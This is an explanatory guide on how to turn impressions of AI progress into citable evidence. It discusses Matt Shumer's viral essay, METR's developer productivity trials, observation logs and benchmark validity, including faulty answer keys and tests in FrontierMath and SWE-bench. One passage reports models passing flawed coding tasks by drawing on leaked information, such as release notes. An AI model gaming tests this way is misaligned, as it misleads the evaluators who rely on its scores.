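# How to turn impressions of AI progress into evidence that others can cite

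## What the claim says and why it is hard to establish at the time

Many people who work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT come to believe that the systems are improving faster than the public expects. They may be right, but they find it hard to convince people who do not already agree. One widely read statement of this belief is "Something Big Is Happening", an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. Shumer posted it on his blog on 9 February 2026 and on the social network X the next day, according to Harry McCracken's *AI is still both more and less amazing than we think* in Fast Company. By 13 February, X had counted more than 80 million views, according to @IT's Japanese summary, *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告* (2026).

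The essay rests largely on Shumer's own experience at work. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shortened version that Fortune ran, Shumer (2026) wrote that he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product. The AI writes the code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes what it finds wrong. When Shumer then tests the app, "it's usually perfect". He expected law, finance, medicine and other office professions to go through the same change soon, and he compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had grasped what Covid would do.

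Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of the AI industry, replied within days in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He objected that Shumer offered "no actual data" for the claim that the latest coding systems can write whole complex apps without errors. Marcus agreed that something had changed recently and that users could leave the newest systems to work alone more than before, but he disputed how reliable the results were. Shumer had published nothing that would let a reader settle the matter.

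### Which statements a stranger could check

In *Something Big Is Being Sold*, a post on a personal blog, Rajat Kumar compared the essay with its sources claim by claim. He found almost nothing false in it, but he did find a series of true statements that left out their conditions.

Shumer's passage about METR holds up when checked, but in a more modest form. METR is a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can finish on their own. As @IT summarised the passage, Shumer wrote that this length had grown from about ten minutes of an expert's time to about five hours, and that it doubled roughly every seven months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports the seven-month doubling, measured over six years. Shumer left out the page's condition that the systems complete tasks of that length with 50% reliability, which means that they fail half the time.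 Marcus and Kumar both complained of this omission and added that the tasks come from a narrow field, chiefly coding.

Shumer's remark that an AI model helped to build itself is a similar case. OpenAI did write this about GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026. Kumar checked OpenAI's documentation and reported that engineers had used early versions of the model to debug deployments, diagnose failed tests and manage computing clusters, which is much less dramatic than a model redesigning itself.

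A quoted prediction needs two checks, one of whether the person said it and one of whether it is right. Shumer cited Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, for the view that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Anyone can verify that Amodei said so, and Kumar traced the words to a May 2025 interview with Axios. But nobody could verify in February 2026 that it would happen. The claim that a market scare had wiped $1 trillion off the value of software companies in a week is easier to check, because it requires only share price records.

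Shumer also made statements that may be true but that readers cannot check. He did not name the apps, publish the code or say how many attempts had failed. He quoted the managing partner of a large law firm, who finds AI significantly more capable every couple of months, but named neither the partner nor the firm. TechRadar's *I tried to tell you about living in AI Time* reproduced his line that the decisions of GPT-5.3 Codex felt "like judgment. Like taste."

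Shumer wrote that anyone who still doubts the progress has not used current models, has a motive to play it down, or is relying on experience from 2024. This claim is worse than unsupported because, as Kumar pointed out, no observation can count against it. Every bad result can be explained by saying that the user had the wrong product. A nearby statement, that free versions lag more than a year behind paid ones, could be tested by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results with those of older models. Nicolle Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, marked this statement as correct, but she did not report such a comparison either.

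Agreement from critics does not supply the missing evidence. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, began by granting that AI can complete complex tasks "at record speeds", and then objected to Shumer's gloomy tone. Their reply does not measure how quickly AI systems are improving, which is different from how quickly they work.

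### The parts of the claim

The claim "AI is advancing faster than the public expected" leaves six questions open, so two people can accept it and mean quite different things.

| Question | Shumer's answer | An answer that others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Which ability? | The technical work of his job | Completing software tasks without human help |
| Measured how? | His impression of the finished app | The length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts |
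| Over which period? | "The last few months" | Between the release dates of two named models |
| Whose expectation? | "Public perception" | The answers of an identified group to one question |
| Recorded when? | No record | On a date before the later model came out |
| Exceeded by how much? | An "enormous" gap | The measured length minus the forecast length, in hours |

The first question is about capability, meaning what an AI system can do under stated conditions, such as the tools, time and number of attempts it has. It doesn't cover what employers do with the system. The Substack essay *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* accepted most of Shumer's facts about capability but faulted him for inferring the effect on jobs from them. It pointed to radiology, where people have predicted for nearly a decade that AI would soon replace the doctors, while their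 number has grown. Weeks likewise treated the growth in ability as documented but rejected the comparison with Covid, because large organisations take years to adopt a new tool. Somebody could therefore underestimate the technology and still overestimate its effect on jobs, and an observer who mixes the two will get no clear answer about either.

The claim also has to replace "AI" with a model version, meaning one release with a name and a date, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex. A reader can't tell from "I asked ChatGPT" which system produced the answer. Shumer himself warned that AI apps often default to a faster, weaker model than the best one they offer, and that the best choice changes every couple of months.

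Finally, an expectation has to be stated as a forecast, which is a statement about a later result, made before the result is known and definite enough to turn out wrong. "The best model will score 45 on this test next December" is a forecast, but "Most people will be blindsided", from Fortune's headline, is too vague to be one.

### Level, rate, acceleration and surprise

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Suppose the best AI model scores 20 points out of 100 on a benchmark in the first year, 40 in the second and 60 in the third. The level in the third year is 60, and the rate of progress is 20 points a year. Acceleration is the change in that rate, which is zero here because the best score rose by 20 points in each interval.

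Surprise is the result minus the forecast, so people who watch the same progress can be surprised by different amounts. The third-year score was 60. Someone who had forecast 45 was surprised by 15 points, and an enthusiast who had forecast 75 was disappointed by 15. Someone who had drawn a straight line through the first two scores had forecast 60 and was not surprised.

Surprise therefore does not prove acceleration. If the third score had been 50, the rate would have fallen from 20 points a year to 10, and the person who forecast 45 would still have been surprised. Shumer's essay contains all of these ideas without separating them. He makes a claim about level when he says that AI does his job better than he does, and a claim about acceleration when he says that new techniques in 2025 unlocked "a much faster pace of progress". He reports surprise when he says that the last few months shocked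 him. Evidence for one of these would not establish the others.

Rate and acceleration have a further difficulty. In the example, progress was steady in points but slowed in percentages, because the score first doubled and then grew by only half. Which description is right depends on how much ability a point represents, and Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argued that for AI nobody knows. If one pupil gets six answers out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better. Benchmark scores can likewise rank models, but equal steps in score need not be equal steps in ability, so progress in ability may be speeding up or slowing down even when scores rise in a straight line.

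When it is unclear how much ability a benchmark point represents, "faster than expected" is easier to establish than "accelerating", provided that somebody wrote the forecast down. If the forecast was 45 and the model scored 60, the result beat the forecast whatever a point represents, because both numbers are on the same scale. Only the size of the surprise in terms of ability remains uncertain.

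### Why the proof comes late

The claim matters most while people can still act on it, which is usually when there is the least evidence for it. One reason is that each benchmark measures only a limited range of ability. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best models now score so high on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, that it is saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, then helped to write a harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model scored 13.4% at its release in early 2025. There is no obvious way to convert an MMLU score into a score on Humanity's Last Exam. Very low scores are also hard to interpret because, as Lewis notes, a model that scores zero seldom has no ability at all. Fast progress makes these problems worse, since benchmarks saturate sooner and the series of comparable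 scores ends just when an observer would most like to have it.

Developers also hold the best data. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI credited GPT-5.3 Codex with a part in its own development, but they would need OpenAI's internal records to learn how many hours of engineers' work the model saved. The companies with such records also sell the systems, which is a reason to read their summaries carefully, though hardly a reason to ignore them.

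The other half of the comparison, what people expected, is often missing. Some forecasting panels record their members' expectations, but most people never write down what they think AI will be able to do next year. Shumer called the gap between public perception and reality enormous without citing a survey of public perception. When McCracken asked Claude, Anthropic's AI system, for a critique of Shumer's essay, the reply also asserted, without citing a survey, that AI is improving faster than most outsiders appreciate.

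Memory is a poor substitute for a written forecast. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to recall having thought it more likely than they did, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher chances to events they believed had happened. Similarly, somebody who expected a score of 45 may remember expecting 55 after seeing a 60, which shrinks the surprise from 15 points to 5.

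People can also misremember the past as more sceptical than it was. Shumer wrote that an AI that tests its own app "would have been unthinkable a year ago", but at least some people had already considered the idea in print. In 2025, METR extrapolated that in under five years AI agents would independently complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

The last difficulty is that people share striking cases more widely than ordinary failures. If 10,000 people try something and 1% of them get a spectacular result, there are 100 true stories to pass around, and a reader who sees only those learns nothing about the other 9,900 attempts. Several replies to Shumer describe some of the missing failures. Marcus cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found the coding tool Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening; it once replaced the correct recordings of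 English sounds in her app with subtly wrong ones of its own. McCracken learned something from Claude's critique of the essay, but on the same day Claude Opus 4.6 kept attributing newspaper comics to the wrong cartoonists. These cases are anecdotes too, like Shumer's. They disprove any claim that the tools always work, but they don't establish how often the tools fail, and a chatbot's ridiculous mistake can also go viral. Users can also misjudge their own successes. As Marcus noted, METR has also found programmers who believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

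### What makes evidence citable

A record is citable evidence if a stranger can find it, see who is responsible for it, check how its result was obtained and tell when it was made. These tests are separate, and Shumer's essay passes some but fails another.

The first test is a stable address, where the reader will find the same text that the writer saw. Shumer's essay appears on his blog, on X and in Fortune, but Fortune's shorter version lacks the passage about METR, so a reader sent there for that passage won't find it. His later posts are separate documents, and at least one is much softer than the original essay. In that post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*, he wrote that a very weird new world may be coming, but added "or we may not!"

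The second is a responsible author, a person or organisation that answers for the statement. Shumer meets this condition, but his managing partner does not. A name also lets readers consider the author's interests and past record. Shumer sells AI products, and McCracken recalled that earlier claims about the benchmark performance of a model Shumer was involved with had turned out to be untrue.

That earlier episode also illustrates the third test, a method that others can repeat or, where a new run is impossible, audit by inspecting the records. According to Kumar, Shumer released the model, Reflection 70B, in September 2024 with a claim of leading benchmark results, and independent researchers could not reproduce them. The claim was wrong, but outsiders could discover this because they had the model and knew which scores to expect. Nobody can check the apps in the 2026 essay this way, so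 the essay fails as evidence of what AI can do, although it is still good evidence of what Shumer said.

The fourth test is whether the record gives a date for itself and for whatever it describes. Even the essay's view count needs a date. Benjamin Hart's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) put the count at 73 million on the morning of 12 February, citing X's "not-always-reliable metrics", and a day later it was more than 80 million. A wrong date can do more damage than a missing one. @IT's summary dates the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the five-hour result, to November 2023, but Anthropic released it in November 2025. A reader who trusted the summary would put the five-hour mark two years too early and, comparing it with the models of early 2026, might conclude that progress had almost stopped.

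## What a personal impression is worth and how to record it

A programmer who says that AI saved three hours today is comparing how long the work took with how long it would have taken without AI. The programmer has to estimate the second figure because the unaided work never happened. In early 2025 METR tested how well people make this comparison by asking programmers how much time AI was saving them and measuring the actual difference in a randomised trial.

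### What programmers felt and what METR measured

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each one listed real pending work, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, the researchers tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. The order matters because developers who already knew the result of the toss could have chosen easier tasks for one side of the comparison.

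When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, for a total of 246. The tasks took two hours on average.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Outside experts who read a detailed description of the study were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

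The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which nobody observes directly because each task is done only once. The measured times also came from the developers' own reports, so people can apparently supply useful data on how many minutes they spent on a task, but much worse data on how many minutes AI saved them.

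Nobody has fully explained the mistake. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study could not settle why the gap exists. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant, Ruby, suspected distraction. Ruby would look at social media while a prompt was running and stay there much longer than the prompt took, though less so during the study. Screen recordings show where the time went, but they don't explain why it felt short. Developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often.

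The 19% figure is now dated. It describes tools from February to June 2025, used by people who knew large and demanding projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might already save time in other settings, and that better tools might do so in this one. The confidence interval was also wide, from 2% to 39% more time. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a repeat with the same tools could have found anything from 55% less time to 193% more, if the effect of AI varies between studies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials.

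The gap of almost 40 percentage points between what people felt and what was measured has held up better than the slowdown, because it concerns people rather than software. But it is also based on 16 people, and METR knows of no other study that has both timed people's work with AI and asked the same people about it.

### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from the trial, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made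 no difference in either group.

METR (2026) called this an unreliable signal and thought the true gain was probably larger, because selection had removed the people and tasks that AI helps most.

By late 2025 many developers were using agents, which are AI systems that carry out a long series of steps on their own. A growing share of them refused to join a METR study that required them to do half of their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led to more refusals. Recruitment therefore missed the developers with the highest hopes for AI.

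Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5 minutes on each of six tasks and 50 minutes on each of the other four, which cuts the total from 1,000 minutes to 770, a saving of 23%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers see only the other six and measure a saving of 5%.

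More tasks dropped out after the coin toss, because some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest of these, the shorter ones remain, and working without AI looks faster than it is. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running.

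METR concluded that its figures were probably a lower bound. It also thought selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, and called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the gain had grown. The possibility of a tenfold gain among the missing tasks is not evidence that one occurred. Selection on social media has the opposite effect, because spectacular results spread furthest. Readers should check whose results are missing before using either kind of figure.

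One way around the problem is to give everybody the same task and have them all use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that did this. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script run faster. The script fine-tunes an AI model, meaning it trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

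This design suits a question about progress because it compares a newer model with an older one. It doesn't measure how much either model saves compared with working by hand, and a result from one task may not carry over to the next. METR published the pilot as a note, a label it uses for unpolished work that has had less review.

### Speed is not the same as value

Even a correct figure for time saved can overstate what AI is worth, because people change what they work on once some tasks become cheap. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. The engineer wants a balance of the two, which METR expresses as

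value = √(number of documents × number of pull requests).

Under this formula, the engineer does best by spending half of an eight-hour day on each kind of work. That produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request before AI, and 4 of each with AI.

The engineer's new output would have taken 24 hours without AI, so "I work three times as fast" is true. But by the formula, the value of the work has risen only from about 1.8 to 4, or 2.2 times. For the old mix of work, AI would have cut the day from 8 hours to 4.8, a gain of about 1.7 times. METR argues that the gain in value generally lies between the other two figures if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. The 2025 trial is a reason to doubt that people know how much AI helps.

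METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth far less than the time it would once have taken. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one.

According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, researchers from MIT and the Wharton School studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents that edit code alongside the developer raised the number of lines written by 741% and the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) by 65%, but the number of software releases by only 20%. Someone who judges progress by lines of code will therefore report a much larger improvement than someone who judges it by releases.

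METR surveyed 349 technical workers about speed and value between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anyone who cites the 3x figure should call it self-reported speed and include the lower value figures.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they know about the gap in the 2025 trial and correct for it, but they may also correct too much, or do work where AI helps less.

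METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described achievements that did not fit METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

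The sample is also self-selected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. People who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views of it, and nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the medians.

The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. These figures may not give a reliable rate of progress, because respondents gave all three in one sitting, and the first from memory. March 2025 also falls within the months of the first trial, when developers felt faster but were slower. If the figure for that month is wrong, any rate calculated from it will be wrong too. The forecast for 2027 is more useful, because METR hopes to question the same people again and could then compare what they expected with what they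 report.

Surveys inside AI companies have similar weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called for outsiders to run such surveys, preferably among employees who understand exactly which kind of gain the question is about.

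METR has since had much closer access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also studied internal data and interviewed staff. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's staff report dramatic gains, which METR calls "challenging to interpret". Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the assessment.

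### The observer's log

Impressions are a good source of hypotheses. Somebody who uses AI all day may notice a new ability months before a researcher has designed a test for it. A properly recorded impression can also show that a certain system did a certain thing at least once, on a certain date, which is enough to refute the claim that no AI system can do it. But an impression can't show how often a system succeeds or how quickly systems improve.

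A log closes part of this gap, and the observer should start it before the first attempt, not after the first success.

| What to record | Why a stranger needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of the run | A product name can refer to a different model a month later |
| Full prompt and any attached files | Small differences in wording can change the result |
| Tools, such as web search or the ability to run code | The same model may fail without them |
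| Every attempt, including abandoned ones | A success rate needs a denominator |
| Each failure, with its output | A near miss and a useless answer are different results |
| Time, with human and machine minutes apart | People can't reconstruct it later, especially if they did other work meanwhile |
| Cost | A result for $5 and a result for $5,000 are different abilities in practice |
| Human help, down to single hints | An expert's hint may have solved the hard part |
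| The judge and the rule for success | Observers tend to be lenient with results that they hoped for |
| Where the task is stored | Later models have to face the same task |

The judge should not know which system did the work. An observer can arrange this easily by removing the names from an older and a newer model's output, shuffling the files and giving them to a colleague. The colleague should also know what good work in the field looks like. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

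If the claim is about time saved, the log must also include tasks done without AI. An observer can copy METR's first trial on a small scale by listing real tasks, estimating how long each will take, tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one, and timing the work. The observer has to follow the coin toss even for tasks that would be miserable to do by hand. Otherwise, the results will have the same selection problem as the second trial.

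Suppose an observer posts, "I described a household budget app in one paragraph, and the AI built it." The post reports one success in one attempt. Even if the observer made no other attempts, this doesn't show that the system's success rate is 100%. A system that succeeds once in 40 attempts will sometimes succeed on the first, and the 95% confidence interval for one success in one attempt runs from about 3% to 100%.

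A reader asks for the log, and the observer goes back through the chat history. It contains 12 runs of the same prompt on the same model, spread over three evenings. In six, the app crashed when it opened. In three, it added up the spending wrongly, and the observer gave up on two more after half an hour. The observer had thought of these 11 runs as warming up and had forgotten most of them. The remaining run produced a working app, but only after the observer pasted in an error message and pointed to the faulty file.

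The record is now 1 success in 12 attempts, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 38%. Without human help, the record is 0 in 12. If each run took half an hour and cost $5, getting one working app took six hours and cost $60. The attempts still support a more modest claim about what the model can do: "With one correction from me, this model built a working app in one of 12 attempts." Others can cite that sentence and, with the prompt and the model version, try to repeat the result.

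The count measures the prompt's reliability only if the observer kept the prompt fixed. If the wording had changed from run to run, the 12 attempts would show how much trial and error this person had needed. The observer would then have to run the final version several more times without changing it to learn how reliable it was.

The stored task becomes more useful when the next model comes out. Suppose the newer model succeeds in 5 of 12 attempts with the same prompt, tools, limit on human help and rule for success. This is still only weak evidence of improvement over the earlier 1 in 12. If the two models were equally good and 6 of the 24 runs succeeded, the newer model would get at least 5 of those successes by chance about 8% of the time. With 48 attempts each and the same success rates, the newer model would have 20 successes against 4, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance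 less than once in a thousand times.

Even then, the result would apply only to budget apps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Two employees, one working on each kind of task, could honestly report opposite impressions of the same agents. An observer who wants to make a broader claim needs a varied set of tasks.

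*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposed keeping such a set and paying engineers to work through it with the latest AI whenever a new model appears. The author estimated that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per model, and stressed that the engineers should swap tasks because people solve a problem faster the second time. A single observer can't afford that, but can keep five or ten tasks from ordinary work and run each several times on every new model.

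## Choosing a benchmark and checking what its score means

An observer with five or ten stored tasks can find out which of two models does better on those tasks. A broader claim requires a larger test or a published benchmark. Planning a test first helps, even if nobody runs it, because the plan shows what a published benchmark would have to measure.

### Turning an impression into a test

Suppose a programmer feels that the newest model fixes bugs much better than the previous one. "Fixing bugs" could mean finding the cause, writing the repair or deciding which bug matters most. The programmer defines it more narrowly as taking a bug report and the project's code and writing, without human help, a repair that the project's maintainer accepts.

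The programmer then needs tasks. The bugs that come to mind first are probably ones where the model did something memorable, so it is safer to list every bug the team closed in the past six months and draw 40 at random. The result will apply to this team's bugs in general, though not to all software.

As with the observer's log, the evaluator has to write a precise scoring rule before the first run. The rule "the maintainer accepts the repair" doesn't specify whether the model has an hour or a day, or whether a repair that works but breaks something else gets any credit.

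A claim that AI is better than people also needs a human baseline, which is people's results on the same test. The colleague who wrote the code would have an advantage over the model, and a colleague given only ten minutes would be at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would use programmers who are new to the project and give them the same bug reports, tools and time limit as the model.

Finally, the programmer writes down which result would count against the impression, such as the newer model leading by fewer than eight bugs. Without this threshold, the programmer might later accept a lead of three as support. Suppose the older model then solves 12 of the 40 bugs and the newer one solves 20. The lead of eight meets the threshold, so the impression has passed a test it could have failed. Both models solved 10 of the same bugs, which leaves 12 that only one model solved, 10 by the newer model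 and 2 by the older. If the models were equally good, the newer one would solve at least 10 of those 12 only about 2% of the time.

### Construct validity

Using a published benchmark saves most of this work, but anyone who cites it also relies on the choices its builders made. Psychologists call how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure its "construct validity". They developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" in an AI model raises the same problem.

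In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested terms. Only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For 27.0% of the benchmarks, the developers chose at least some tasks because they were easy to get.

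Convenient tasks can subtly distort a benchmark score. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A required answer format can also distort the score, because a model may solve a problem but lose the point for its punctuation.

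A benchmark can be valid evidence for one claim but weak evidence for another. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, generally valid as a measure of how well models solve such problems. They are more doubtful about it as evidence of logical reasoning, since the problems also test reading comprehension. Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that they had seen some of the original ones.

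The review covers only papers from six academic conferences, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. A benchmark may also be valid even if its paper never argues that it is. The low figure for statistical testing still matters, because many benchmarks are small. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, has 43 problems, two public and 41 private. Each private problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a single lucky answer can put one model ahead of another.

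### Wrong answer keys

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours. Its developer, the research organisation Epoch AI, had mathematicians check each problem and arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. But in May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

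Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

A wrong answer key takes points away from models that solve the problem correctly, so it lowers the scores of the best models most. The corrections to FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's posts. The old scores were therefore a fair guide to which model was better, but not to how good the models were. Comparing an old score on version 1 with a new score on version 2 would count the corrections as progress. Epoch has rescored some older models on version 2, and those are the scores to use.

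### Faulty tests

Tasks in a coding benchmark usually have no single right answer, because programmers can repair the same bug in many ways. The benchmark uses automatic tests to check whether a repair works, but these tests can reject correct repairs and accept faulty ones.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. For each task, the model receives a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before developers addressed it. The model succeeds if its code changes pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed the bad ones.

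By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each task, and that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the problem but chooses another name fails. Another task has tests for three bugs but describes only one of them.

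The 59.4% is easy to misquote because it is a share of the tasks OpenAI chose to audit after a model had struggled with them, not of all 500. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. If all 82 are impossible without knowing the answers and the other 418 are sound, a system that has never seen the answers can score at most 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, was less than three points below that limit, which left almost no room to measure further progress.

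The 83.6% ceiling is approximate. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might still solve some, for example by guessing the right function name. OpenAI also didn't audit the other 362 tasks. A score above the ceiling would be a reason to suspect that the system had seen answers, but not proof. A system that scores lower may also have seen answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which named an option that the tests required but the task description didn't mention.

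OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, in which a filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

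That would suggest a ceiling of about 70%, yet the best model had already scored 80.3%. This is partly because some faulty tests are too lenient and let an incomplete repair pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Excluding those tasks leaves 170 to 180 in which a correct repair might fail, which raises the ceiling to between 75% and 77%. The best score is still about 26 to 36 tasks above that. The model may have passed some of these by guessing well and others because the answers had leaked.

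Large differences in SWE-bench Pro scores can still be informative despite the benchmark's faults. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty tests that stayed the same throughout can't explain that 57-point rise, although leaked answers might explain some of it. But the faults could account for a three-point difference between two models near the top.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule for leaderboard publishers: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on the tasks that survive the audit. Readers can apply the same rule. If a coding score comes without any of these, it is safer to cite it only for large differences.

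### The harness

The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and limits. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness moved one model's score by 37 points.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who were new to the game. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains, the formula squares the ratio of human to AI actions, so an AI that completes a level with twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only 25% of the credit. Later levels also count for more, according to *Schema* (2026). An AI that finished every game but took twice the baseline number of actions on each level would score 25%, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the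 AI solved 60% of the games.

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results the same day. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

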